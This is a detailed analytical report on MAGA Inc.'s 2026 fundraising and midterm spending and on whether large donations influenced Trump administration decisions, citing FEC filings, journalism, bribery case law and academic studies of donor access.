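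Tom Brown, an Anthropic co-founder with an estimated fortune of $15.5 billion, has recently begun giving to Republican causes. Shultz found only three earlier federal donations from him, all to Democrats: $35 to Bernie Sanders in 2016, $250 to a House candidate in Virginia in 2021 and $2,900 to one in Oregon in 2022. Brown's wife, the entrepreneur Michelle Valentine, made more than half a dozen maximum donations to Republicans in April 2026. Shultz found no earlier federal donations from her.

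She made the donations during a dispute between Anthropic and the administration. The Pentagon had designated the company a supply-chain risk in late February, and Anthropic had sued over the decision in March. Brown became one of the company's main contacts with the White House. Shultz sees the couple's turn toward the Republicans as a conveniently timed rebranding, while The Wall Street Journal reports that they have privately described themselves as allies of the party.

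The timing supports Shultz's suspicion, but the sums in April were small. Valentine could legally give at most $7,000 per candidate, so donations to even a dozen candidates would have totaled no more than $84,000. NBC's test would miss donations this small, but they can also help a company's leaders build relationships in Washington.

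## How MAGA Inc. spent the money in 2026

MAGA Inc. spent nearly everything it had on the 2026 midterms, and Republicans lost both chambers of Congress. It began the year with $304.4 million, raised another $170.3 million and had spent $471.2 million by November 23, leaving $3.5 million, according to its December 3 report. The earlier super PAC with the same short name spent nearly $377 million on the 2024 elections, when Trump was running, according to Singh.

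*How MAGA Inc. Spent Its Money in the Final Weeks* (Greenwood, 2026) treats the committee's $471 million in spending as the total for the whole election cycle, but that figure covers only 2026. The committee also spent about $8 million in 2025.

### A late start

MAGA Inc. spent only about $210,000 in January and February. At the end of August it still had nearly $416 million, and Republicans in Congress were complaining that Trump was not using the money to defend their narrow majorities. Kalra (2026) reports in *Trump's Super PAC Is Running Midterm Ads* that much of his spending until then had gone to candidates he favored in primaries. The nonprofit Securing American Greatness began running the first general-election advertisements on September 2. They cost around $1 million and were mostly about Trump.

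Three days later, MAGA Inc. reported spending $10 million on television and digital ads for Ken Paxton, the Republican Senate candidate in Texas. The Washington Examiner's *MAGA Inc. sends $10 million to back Paxton in Texas* calls this the committee's first major spending in a competitive general-election race that year.

MAGA Inc. had $164.3 million left on October 14. By November 23, it had spent another $170.7 million and raised only $9.9 million. Much of the effort was defensive. By mid-September, two super PACs aligned with Trump had reserved more than $150 million in advertising, mainly in strongly Republican states and districts that had become competitive (Keith and Fowler, 2026, *Republican 'cavalry' arrives with a Trump-backed $150 million ad blitz*).

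### Where the "other disbursements" went

MAGA Inc. reported $42.4 million of its 2026 spending, or 9 percent, as independent expenditures. It put the other $428.8 million on Line 29 of the FEC form, "Other Disbursements". Most of this money ended up paying for campaign advertising. MAGA Inc. entered nothing on the lines for operating costs and contributions to other committees, so Line 29 includes both its consultants' bills and its transfers to other political groups.

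Just over three-quarters of the $428.8 million went to two new super PACs. Greenwood reports that No Going Back PAC, which formed in September, received $265 million and Safety & Affordability PAC about $61.5 million. Both spent heavily for and against candidates. PaidForPolitics' *Scorecard*, which uses FEC filings through November 13, puts their spending at $269.9 million and $63.2 million in general-election races that had a declared winner. MAGA Inc. therefore supplied nearly all the money they spent, and adding the three groups' totals would count about $326 million twice.

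The table lists the payments Greenwood identifies in MAGA Inc.'s report for October 15 to November 23. They make up about 95 percent of the group's spending in that period.

| Recipient | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| No Going Back PAC | $65 million | Transfer |
| Safety & Affordability PAC | $36.5 million | Transfer |
| Momentum Digital Strategy | $31 million | Digital advertising |
| Del Ray Media | Nearly $25 million | Advertising, including $7.2 million against James Talarico |
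| Congressional Leadership Fund | $1.45 million | Transfer |
| Patriot Grassroots | $1.3 million | Field consulting |
| DonorBureau | $1.1 million | Text messages |
| Freedom Caucus Fund | $1 million | Transfer |
| McLaughlin & Associates | $471,000 | Polling |

Greenwood writes that the $31 million for Momentum favored Republican candidates, including Senator Jon Husted of Ohio and Mike Rogers in Michigan. Very little of it can have been independent expenditures, because MAGA Inc. reported only $7.8 million of those in the period, and $7.2 million of that paid for advertising against Talarico. Momentum probably placed advertisements that named candidates without openly urging a vote, which MAGA Inc.'s unlimited account is also allowed to buy. Most of the other $18 million or so that went to Del Ray may have been spent the same way.

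Before October 15, MAGA Inc. had made about $41 million in disbursements besides its transfers to the two super PACs. Greenwood's article, which focuses on the final weeks, does not break that sum down.

### Texas and the other races

MAGA Inc. spent $37.6 million on the Texas Senate race, or 85 percent of its independent expenditures, according to PaidForPolitics. Those expenditures totaled $44.1 million for or against 88 candidates, including spending on the 2025 special election in Tennessee.

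| Candidate | Race | MAGA Inc.'s spending | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| James Talarico (D) | Texas Senate | $30.1 million against | Won |
| Ken Paxton (R) | Texas Senate | $7.5 million for | Lost |
| Aftyn Behn (D) | Tennessee 7th District, 2025 | $846,000 against | Lost |
| Matt Van Epps (R) | Tennessee 7th District, 2025 | $844,000 for | Won |
| Darline Graham (R) | South Carolina Senate | $828,000 for | Lost |
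| Abdul El-Sayed (D) | Michigan Senate | $354,000 against | Won |
| Sherrod Brown (D) | Ohio Senate | $240,000 against | Won |

Martinez (2026) reports in *Trump's Super PAC Drops $10 Million in Texas Senate Race* that Republicans had pleaded for help in Texas for weeks before MAGA Inc. spent its first $10 million there, and that some criticized Trump for not spending earlier.

Outside Texas, these figures greatly understate how much of MAGA Inc.'s money reached a race. In Maine's 2nd District, MAGA Inc. itself spent $105,000 against the Democrat, Matt Dunlap, while Safety & Affordability PAC reserved $4.4 million in advertising (Shepherd, 2026, *Mystery PAC tied to Donald Trump spends big in Maine's 2nd District*).

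Democrats won 56 Senate seats and their largest House majority since 1990, Greenwood reports.

### Why only 1 percent backed winners

PaidForPolitics calculates that 1 percent of MAGA Inc.'s outside spending in general-election races with a declared winner went to supporting the winner or opposing the loser. That was $505,000 out of $41.3 million.

Texas accounts for about 91 percent of the $41.3 million, so the result there nearly determines the score. If Paxton had won, the score would have been about 92 percent. Without Texas, it would be about 14 percent. The calculation leaves out the Tennessee special election, where MAGA Inc. spent $1.7 million on the winning side. Including it would raise the score to about 5 percent.

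The $41.3 million is also less than a tenth of what MAGA Inc. spent in 2026. No Going Back scored 4 percent and Safety & Affordability 14 percent. Combining both with MAGA Inc. gives a score of about 5 percent on $374 million, which is still very poor. The combined score is a fairer measure of how often the money was on the winning side.

Other Republican groups did about as badly. The main super PACs for Republican Senate and House candidates scored 3 and 4 percent, while their Democratic counterparts scored 100 and 91 percent. Such large gaps between the parties suggest that the scores mostly reflect a Democratic wave in the contested races, much more than how well each group chose its races or made its advertisements.

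A MAGA Inc. spokesperson said the spending kept competitive races close, according to EconoTimes' *Trump-Aligned MAGA Inc. Had Less Than $3.5 Million After Midterm Spending* (2026). That could be true even though most of the candidates lost, because a win-loss record doesn't measure whether spending moved votes. Cutting an opponent's lead from eight points to two still counts as a loss, and a safe candidate's victory counts as a win even if the spending made no difference. Testing the claim would require comparing the candidates' margins with those in similar races where Trump's groups spent little.

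### What the advertisements were about

The published descriptions of the advertisements mention hospitals, taxes, crime and Trump himself, but not AI. Legum (2026), in *How Trump is spending his $400 million war chest*, examined three from No Going Back and judged all of them false or misleading:

- **New Hampshire:** The group accused Chris Pappas, the Democratic Senate candidate, of voting against money for rural hospitals. Pappas had opposed Trump's budget bill, which cut Medicaid spending in rural areas by $137 billion over ten years and offset only about a third of that with a new fund.
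- **Georgia:** It accused Senator Jon Ossoff of voting to raise taxes on working families by more than $16 billion. The figure came from an estimate of how a minimum tax on profitable corporations might indirectly affect wages and share prices.
- **North Carolina:** It blamed Roy Cooper, the former governor, for the early release of a man later charged with murder. The man had left prison in November 2020, three months before Cooper signed the settlement that the advertisement referred to.

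No Going Back also sent mail in Michigan accusing El-Sayed of wanting to shorten the sentences of murderers and rapists.

These are a few examples from a campaign that cost hundreds of millions of dollars, so other advertisements may have been about AI. But AI was evidently not a main theme of the ones that attracted attention. The Brockmans' $25 million equals about 5 percent of the money MAGA Inc. had available in 2026. Because the committee pools its money, nobody can trace their donation to a particular advertisement. A donor who cares about AI could reasonably support a campaign about hospitals and crime if they thought a Republican Congress was more likely to pass the AI laws they wanted.

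Legum thinks Trump's operation used a new name outside Texas because the MAGA label had become unpopular. An advertisement that MAGA Inc. pays for directly must name the committee. The Michigan mail named only No Going Back PAC, whose website refers to its "founders and funders" without identifying them (Legum, 2026, *This tool makes everyone a campaign finance expert*). As with Leading the Future's advertisements, a voter would have to trace the money through two committees to find the original donors. The new committees made that harder, though the operation may have had other reasons for setting them up.

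### Trump's claim that he controls the money

In the summer of 2026, Trump repeatedly said that he decided how MAGA Inc. spent its money. When an interviewer from Punchbowl News described the super PAC as controlled by his allies, he replied, "Not my allies, I control it." On September 4, he told reporters in the Oval Office that the fund was "my money that I control" and that he chose what to do with it.

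Campaign Legal Center (2026) quoted these remarks in an FEC complaint against Trump, MAGA Inc. and its treasurer, Charles Gantt. Common Dreams reported the complaint on September 25 in *Watchdog Says Trump Control of $400 Million Political War Chest* (2026).

The complaint relies on the ban on soft money, which is money raised outside the federal limits on who may give and how much. Federal officeholders and the groups they control may not raise, direct or spend soft money in federal elections. This ban is separate from the rule on coordination, so if Trump controls MAGA Inc., the committee could break the ban even if it keeps every advertisement independent of the candidates it helps.

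The complaint's reasoning implies that if Trump controls MAGA Inc., the super PAC should never have accepted gifts above the federal limits. A $1 million gift is 200 times the usual annual limit of $5,000.

Trump's own statements are strong evidence that he controls the fund, because he volunteered them more than once and corrected an interviewer who had assumed otherwise. But he is unreliable on the fund's details. On September 4 he also said that it held close to a billion dollars, more than twice what it had at the end of August. He could have exaggerated his role too. Messages or testimony showing who approved the large transfers that fall would be better evidence.

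Trump still spoke of the spending as his own after the complaint. On October 20, he wrote that more than $300 million had already gone to advertising, rallies and other election work, and that it was "my Great Honor to do so" for the Republican Party, according to Inquisitr's *Trump's super PAC MAGA Inc. spent $471 million in midterms Republicans lost* (2026). His figure roughly matches the $300.5 million that MAGA Inc. had spent in 2026 by October 14.

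MAGA Inc. does not appear to have answered the complaint publicly, and the FEC may not be able to rule on it soon. Sellers (2026) wrote in a personal newsletter in late October, *Trump Is Violating Campaign-Finance Law in Plain Sight*, that the commission had too few members to act, and blamed Trump and Republican leaders for the vacancies.

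## Did the gifts change government decisions?

No published document or testimony shows Trump or an official agreeing to a decision in return for a gift to MAGA Inc. Some of the gifts may still have changed decisions. The case for that is much stronger for some donors than for others, depending mostly on whether Trump had taken the donor's side before the gift and how many other people gained from the decision.

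### Comparing the cases

| Donor and gift | Decision at stake | Trump's position before the gift | Who gained | Official explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greg and Anna Brockman, $25 million | Federal action against state AI laws | Already in favor | AI companies in general | The country needs a single standard |
| William Ford, $1.25 million | Delay and terms of the TikTok sale | Had promised to save the app, but not on what terms | All ByteDance shareholders | The sale needed time, and the deal meets the law |
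| Oliver Burckhardt and Scott Madden, $5 million | Delay and withdrawal of a Medicare coverage rule | Had shared a post against the rule before the 2024 election, according to an industry lawyer; attacked it again six days after the gift | Makers of more than 150 products | A policy review for the delay, none for the withdrawal |
| Alex Karp, $1 million | Contracts with ICE and the Army | Agencies already used Palantir | Palantir | A general denial that donors get special treatment |
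| Isabela Herrera, $3.5 million | Plea deal and pardon for her father | None known | Three defendants | The case was a political prosecution |
| Elizabeth Fago, $1 million | Pardon for her son | None known | Her son | Mercy for a family that the Biden administration had targeted |

The Brockmans gave 25 times as much as Fago, but their gift is less likely to have changed a government decision. Trump had called for a single federal standard on AI weeks before they gave, and his December order helped AI companies that had given him nothing. Trump's pardon of Fago's son helped only the son, and Trump had not acted on the pardon application before she gave.

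A favorable decision soon after a gift is much better evidence of influence when the decision was unlikely to begin with. To use made-up numbers, suppose Trump had a 90 percent chance of signing the AI order without the Brockmans' money. A gift that made the order certain would have raised its chances by only a ninth. If a man in Paul Walczak's position had a 5 percent chance of a pardon without his mother's gift, a gift that made the pardon certain would have made it 20 times as likely. But Walczak's real chances were probably better than an ordinary applicant's even without the $1 million, since he could already cite the millions of dollars his mother had raised.

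Herrera's case also concerns a few named people, but her father had other ways to reach the government. *Hundreds of Big Post-Election Donors Have Benefited From Trump's Return to Office* (Yourish, Vogel and Smart, 2025), a New York Times investigation, quotes John Keller, who once oversaw the Justice Department division that handled the prosecution. He called the gap between the original charges and the plea deal "striking" and saw political considerations at work. Those considerations could include a donation, but they could equally be the defense's argument that prosecutors had gone after Trump's allies.

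Palantir's contracts benefited a single company, but it had supplied the same agencies for years. Karp gave $1 million, but Yourish and colleagues found that Palantir itself gave $10 million toward the White House ballroom and $5 million to America250, a nonprofit that organizes celebrations of the country's 250th anniversary. The ban on contractors' political contributions covers neither gift. A Palantir official told Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, that the company neither sought nor was offered special consideration for the ballroom money.

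### What bribery law requires

Federal law prohibits offering an official something of value in return for an official act, and it prohibits the official from agreeing to the trade. The payment can go to someone else, including a super PAC. Because the crime lies in the agreement, an official who would have made the same decision anyway can still be guilty of bribery. A gift can also change a decision without a bribe, for example by getting the donor a meeting where he makes a good argument.

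The law gives political contributions extra protection because almost every candidate takes money from people who want something from the government. In *McCormick v. United States* (1991), the Supreme Court ruled that an official who accepts a contribution commits extortion only if he takes it in return for an explicit promise to do or not do something official. Lower courts have applied much the same test to bribery charges over contributions. The promise doesn't have to be in writing, and jurors may infer it from what people said and did.

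The dates of a gift and a decision can support the claim that the gift changed the decision, but they cannot prove it on their own. The dates would be the same whether the donor and the president made a bargain or the donor merely hoped for a favor and the president was going to act anyway.

A similar case failed in court because prosecutors did not prove an explicit exchange. Salomon Melgen, a Florida eye doctor, gave $600,000 to a super PAC that supported Senate Democrats. Senator Robert Menendez, a New Jersey Democrat, pressed officials on Melgen's behalf in a Medicare billing dispute. After the jury deadlocked, the judge acquitted both men in January 2018 of the charges that rested on political contributions. A jury convicted Menendez in a separate case in 2024. The public evidence about Extremity Care's owners is similar in kind: a large gift, a conversation about Medicare and a helpful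 decision.

The act also has to be official. In *McDonnell v. United States* (2016), the Supreme Court ruled that arranging a meeting or hosting an event is not by itself an official act. A pardon or a Medicare rule clearly counts, but a seat at a candlelight dinner does not. A separate law against rewarding federal officials for past acts covers only things they receive personally, so it would not normally apply to money for a super PAC.

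A case against Trump himself would face another obstacle. In *Trump v. United States* (2024), the Supreme Court gave presidents absolute immunity from prosecution for using their core constitutional powers, which include pardons. It also limited the evidence prosecutors may use about a president's reasons for other official acts. Donors have no such immunity, but the Justice Department would have to investigate them, and it reports to Trump.

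The idea of an exchange also limits what Congress can do about donations. The Supreme Court allows campaign finance rules only if they target quid pro quo corruption (the trade of money for favors) or its appearance, according to *The appearance and the reality of quid pro quo corruption* (Robertson, Winkelman and colleagues, 2016). Many critics of MAGA Inc. have a broader worry. The Brennan Center's *Political Donors Should Not Be Above the Law* argues that pardons and legal favors for donors blur the line between public duty and private gain and erode trust in government, an argument that does not depend on proving a bribe.

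### Five explanations for a gift

A donor may give $1 million to a president's super PAC to buy a decision or for at least four other reasons, each of which would leave different evidence.

| Explanation | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| The gift bought a decision | Messages or testimony connecting the two, or officials overruling their staff for donors but not for similar people who gave nothing |
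| The gift bought access | Guest lists and call records showing that donors reached Trump when similar people could not |
| The donor was rewarding a policy Trump had already chosen | A gift that follows the policy, with no further request |
| The donor wanted protection from Trump | Gifts from people he had attacked or could easily harm, or fundraisers' warnings about not giving |
| The donor agreed with Trump | Support for the same causes at times when the donor had nothing to gain |

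A donor can have several of these motives at once. The motive also doesn't determine whether the donor gets a favor, since a gift meant to buy one may fail and a gift made out of conviction may still lead to one.

There is good evidence that gifts bought access. At least 100 of the 346 donors that Yourish and colleagues examined had attended exclusive White House events with Trump, joined him on foreign trips, or done both. People familiar with the fundraising say that Trump closely follows which companies have given and how much, and that lobbyists advise clients to give to win him over. Harrison Fields, a former White House spokesman who became a lobbyist in 2025, said of donors, "These people are not getting coerced. They are making business decisions."

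In a few cases, reporters can trace a donor's access to a government decision. Crosby and Sims describe a meeting at one of Trump's golf courses in April 2026, two days after the tobacco company Reynolds American gave MAGA Inc. $5 million. Its executives complained about the ban on fruit-flavored vapes. Trump called the head of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before the meeting ended, and within a week the companies could sell them. This is stronger evidence than the dates of the gift and the decision alone because it includes the steps between them, but it doesn't show whether Trump would have met the executives if Reynolds had given nothing. Kim Rivers, the head of the marijuana retailer Trulieve, declined to answer that question about her own meetings with him.

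The evidence that companies give for protection comes mainly from anonymous sources. Three people familiar with the fundraising told the Times that some companies give because they fear that Trump will attack them publicly or use the government against them. The Brennan Center cites reports that Trump met executives after the election, pressed them to give and berated those who had not. Fields's remark is evidence against this motive, but he represents donors and would have little reason to describe them as frightened.

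A gift does not guarantee protection. The poultry producer Pilgrim's Pride gave $5 million to Trump's inauguration, more than any other donor. The administration later withdrew a proposed salmonella rule for poultry companies, but in November 2025 Trump ordered an investigation of the company's Brazilian owner, JBS, and three other meatpackers. Extremity Care got a delay and then a payment cut of about 90 percent. These results are evidence against a simple exchange of money for decisions, but donors may still have been paying for a hearing that sometimes gets them the decision they want.

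Agreement with Trump is the hardest explanation to test when donors are new, because they have little history of giving. Asha Jadeja's account of her gift is mostly about shared views. Greg Brockman's post expresses both agreement and approval of policies already under way, so it fits both explanations. Neither account can rule out that the donor also hoped for something in return.

### Research on what donations buy

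The effects of donations are hard to measure because people tend to give to politicians who already agree with them. A politician who votes the way a donor wants may be acting on the beliefs that attracted the donation. The best studies get around this problem by randomizing something or by finding situations where chance decided the outcome.

*Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials* (Kalla and Broockman, 2016) reports a randomized experiment run with the liberal group CREDO Action. In summer 2013, the group asked 191 House members' offices for meetings with the members on behalf of local supporters who wanted to ban a chemical. All the supporters had given to political campaigns, but only the emails to a random third of the offices described them as donors. The other emails called them constituents.

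The member of Congress or the chief of staff attended a meeting in 12.5 percent of the offices that knew about the donations and in 2.4 percent of the others. That is about eight meetings out of 64 requests and three out of 127, so the size of the effect is uncertain, but chance alone would rarely produce such a gap. The donors mainly got to see more senior people, and were not much more likely to get a meeting of any kind (48.4 percent against 43.3 percent).

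Kalla and Broockman argue that big donors must get a hearing even more easily, since the visitors in their experiment were not wealthy or well known. That seems likely for donors to MAGA Inc., which has sold seats at dinners with the president. But the experiment provides almost no evidence about decisions. Only nine legislators signed on to the bill during the study, and the share was the same in both groups. Members of Congress also face reelection and Trump does not, so he must have other reasons to value donations.

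In an experiment reported in *Do political donors have greater access to government officials?*, Jenkins, Landgrave and Martinez sent public records requests to municipalities in five states and found no evidence that donors had better access. But officials have a legal duty to answer records requests. Favoritism is more likely where officials have more discretion, as a president does in deciding whom to dine with or whether to consider a pardon.

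#### Returns to companies

Anthony Fowler, Haritz Garro and Jörg Spenkuch looked for a financial return on corporate contributions. According to their research brief for the Cato Institute, they used data on nearly 19,000 elections and nearly 3,000 companies over more than three decades. If politicians reward their contributors, a company's share price should rise when a candidate it supported wins.

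The researchers' main test used very close elections, where luck largely decides who wins. A company's share price moved almost identically whether its candidate barely won or barely lost. The researchers also tracked betting odds during Senate campaigns and found nearly the same result. They could rule out an average benefit larger than 0.3 percent of a company's value for each additional winner it supported.

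This is good evidence against the idea that ordinary corporate contributions routinely buy valuable favors. It is weaker evidence about MAGA Inc., for three reasons:

- A company's political committee can give a candidate no more than $5,000 per election, or 0.5 percent of the smallest gift on NBC's list.
- Most elected officials share power with many others, while a president can grant a pardon or halt enforcement of a law alone.
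- For a company worth $100 billion, 0.3 percent is $300 million. A benefit too small for the study to detect could still repay a $1 million gift many times over.

The study would also miss any benefit that does not affect a company's share price, such as a pardon for a donor's son.

#### Tariff exemptions in Trump's first term

The closest research to the donors' cases concerns decisions by Trump's first administration. From 2018, companies could ask the US trade representative to exempt particular products from new tariffs on Chinese goods. *The Political Economy of Tariff Exemption Grants* (Fotak, Lee and colleagues, 2024) compared 7,015 requests, of which the government approved 14.6 percent.

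An increase of one standard deviation in a company's giving to Republicans in the 2016 election cycle, relative to its size, went with a chance of approval 3.94 percentage points higher. The same increase in giving to Democrats went with a chance 3.40 points lower. BNN Bloomberg (2024) puts the Republican increase at $35,000, enough to raise a company's chance of approval from about one in seven to nearly one in five.

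Requests that met the official criteria were also more likely to succeed. The researchers estimate that political spending added a net total of about 94 approvals. They tried to rule out other explanations by leaving out particular states and industries and by accounting for the number of jobs involved. But the contributions weren't random, so some unmeasured difference between Republican and Democratic donors could still explain part of the gap.

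The results fit quid pro quo less well than they fit officials favoring companies on their own side and penalizing those on the other. Fotak and colleagues interpret them as strong evidence of quid pro quo, but that reading is too narrow, because the companies gave at least two years before the tariffs. The researchers chose such early contributions because a company could not have given in 2016 in exchange for an exemption from a tariff that did not yet exist.

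That kind of favoritism does not require a bargain, and it could apply to all the donors on NBC's list. It would also give companies a reason to donate before they want anything specific, as many did in the weeks before the 2025 inauguration.

An inspector general oversaw exemptions from the steel and aluminum tariffs, and the researchers found no link between those exemptions and contributions. The program for Chinese goods had no effective outside oversight. If oversight explains the difference in results, donations should matter most for pardons, which the president can grant alone, and less for Medicare payment rates, which an agency has to propose and justify publicly. The outcomes for Fago and Extremity Care are consistent with that, but two cases are far too few to test it.

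Fotak and colleagues caution that they studied one program under one administration. The contributions they studied were also much smaller than those to MAGA Inc. and went to Republican politicians in general.

#### Investors' expectations

Studies of share prices show that investors expect companies to benefit from ties to Trump. *How CEO donations drive stock prices* (Koch and Schiereck) found that shares in companies whose chief executives gave more to Republicans did better after the 2024 election. *Presidential Power and Shareholder Wealth* (Schabus) reports a similar gain after the 2016 election for companies with personal network ties to Trump. Neither result shows that the government made a decision for a donor, because investors can be wrong and executives who support Republicans may run companies that Republican policies would help anyway.

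### Lists of donors who benefited

Journalists and advocacy groups have compiled long lists of Trump donors who later benefited. In the most thorough, a Times investigation from December 2025, Yourish and colleagues identified 346 people and organizations that had each given at least $250,000 after the 2024 election to causes Trump favored, including 81 donors to MAGA Inc. They concluded that at least 197 of the 346, or 57 percent, had benefited or belonged to industries that had. They also wrote that it is not possible to prove that any donation led directly to favorable treatment.

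The Times started with donors and then looked for benefits, so its count includes up to 149 donors for whom it found none. The count is therefore more informative than a collection of striking cases, but it has no comparison group. If 57 percent of similar non-donors also benefited, the donations may have made no difference. That is quite possible, because the Times counts donors in any industry that Trump's policies helped, and those policies also helped non-donors in the same industries. It also counts access to the president as a benefit.

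The other lists tell readers less about how common such benefits are:

- CNN reported in June 2026 that at least four of the five donors of $1 million or more in MAGA Inc.'s latest monthly filing had federal contracts or were trying to influence policy. Political Wire quotes its judgment that the evidence "is circumstantial, but the list is long." Having business before the government is not the same as getting a favor, and most large companies have some.
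- Crosby and Sims accept that correlation does not prove causation but see a pattern in the gifts and favorable decisions they describe. In one case, the FDA warned the drug company QOL Medical about misleading marketing, and its chief executive gave MAGA Inc. $1 million within the 15 days the company had to reply. The FDA had taken no further action by July.
- Center for American Progress Action's *How President Trump and His Administration Are Benefiting MAGA Inc. Super PAC* (2026), also from September, presents contracts, pardons and regulatory actions as benefits to donors. The liberal group's sister organization widened the argument to all of Trump's financial backers in Center for American Progress' *Tracking the Return on Investment of Trump’s Backers* (2026).

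The federal government makes thousands of decisions a year, so a reporter who looks for one that helped a large company will usually find it. There is a real pattern only if donors did better than non-donors, and lists of donors who benefited leave out those like Lynsi Snyder-Ellingson and Jerry Jones, who are not known to have received a favor. Still, a long list is stronger evidence than a single case when it includes specific requests followed by quick, unusual responses, as with Reynolds.

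*Lockheed, Palantir, and Amazon helped fund Trump's White House ballroom* (Gioino, 2026) reports that corporate donors to the ballroom received more than $50 billion in new or expanded government contracts in six months. Judging whether the donations affected that total requires an estimate of what the companies would have received without donating, since some, such as Lockheed Martin, were among the government's largest suppliers long before the ballroom.

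White House spokeswoman Liz Huston rejected the argument, telling the Times that Trump's only motivation is improving Americans' lives and that his donors "should be celebrated, not attacked." The Financial Times also found that dozens of donors had benefited but reported no evidence of illegal conduct, according to The Daily Beast's *Bombshell Analysis Questions Depth of Trump’s ‘Quid Pro Quo’ Donor Deals*.

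#### A comparison researchers could make

Enforcement cases are one way to test whether donors got better treatment. In its first year, the administration canceled at least 162 enforcement actions against companies and halted 14 more, according to a Public Citizen count in Bloomberg Law's *White-Collar Enforcement Sinks Under Trump, Group Says* (2026). Some of the companies were donors. Public Citizen's *Canceled Corporate Enforcement* (2026) attributes 53 of the actions to the Justice Department, 45 to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau and 30 to the SEC.

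That list contains only cases the government dropped or froze. A researcher would need every case that was open when Trump took office, including those that continued, to test whether agencies dropped a larger share of donors' cases than of similar cases against companies that gave nothing.

Comparing donors with non-donors matters because enforcement has weakened for everyone. The NYU Pollack Center for Law & Business found that the SEC recovered $108 million in profits and interest from public companies and their subsidiaries in fiscal 2025, the lowest amount for any year in the center's database. Many donors would therefore have escaped penalties without giving anything.

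Even this test would leave some doubt, because companies that donate may also hire better lawyers and lobbyists. And if most companies in an industry gave out of fear, there would be few non-donors to compare them with.

### The argument that such giving is not new

Trump's defenders can fairly reply that rich people with government business have long given to presidents' causes. NBC News cites Building Back Together, a pro-Biden nonprofit with undisclosed donors that raised almost $41 million while Biden's new administration was drafting major laws on Covid relief, taxes and infrastructure.

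Other precedents include the $1 million that Lockheed Martin and Boeing each gave to Biden's inauguration, the same amount they gave to Trump's. The Daily Beast notes that the solar company First Solar gave $1.5 million to support Biden's 2020 campaign and later gained from the green energy subsidies in his Inflation Reduction Act. Democrats had long supported such subsidies, so that gift is much more like the Brockmans' than Fago's.

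These precedents show that donors sought influence before Trump, but they don't show that the money had no effect. Trump's case also differs from them, first in the far larger sums raised for a president who cannot run again. Trump has attended donor dinners, reportedly keeps track of who has given and has publicly claimed control of the super PAC's money. Bob Bauer, who was White House counsel under Barack Obama, told the Financial Times that Trump's "open transactionalism" sets him apart, though past administrations had also faced accusations that money bought favors.

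Reporters could search MAGA Inc.'s filings for people who later received pardons, contracts or jobs, but the secrecy of Biden's nonprofit, Building Back Together, prevented a similar search. The lack of a similar list for Biden is therefore weak evidence that his donors received less. Trump also benefits from secrecy for money that reaches him through Securing American Greatness and for ballroom gifts that the White House has let donors make anonymously.
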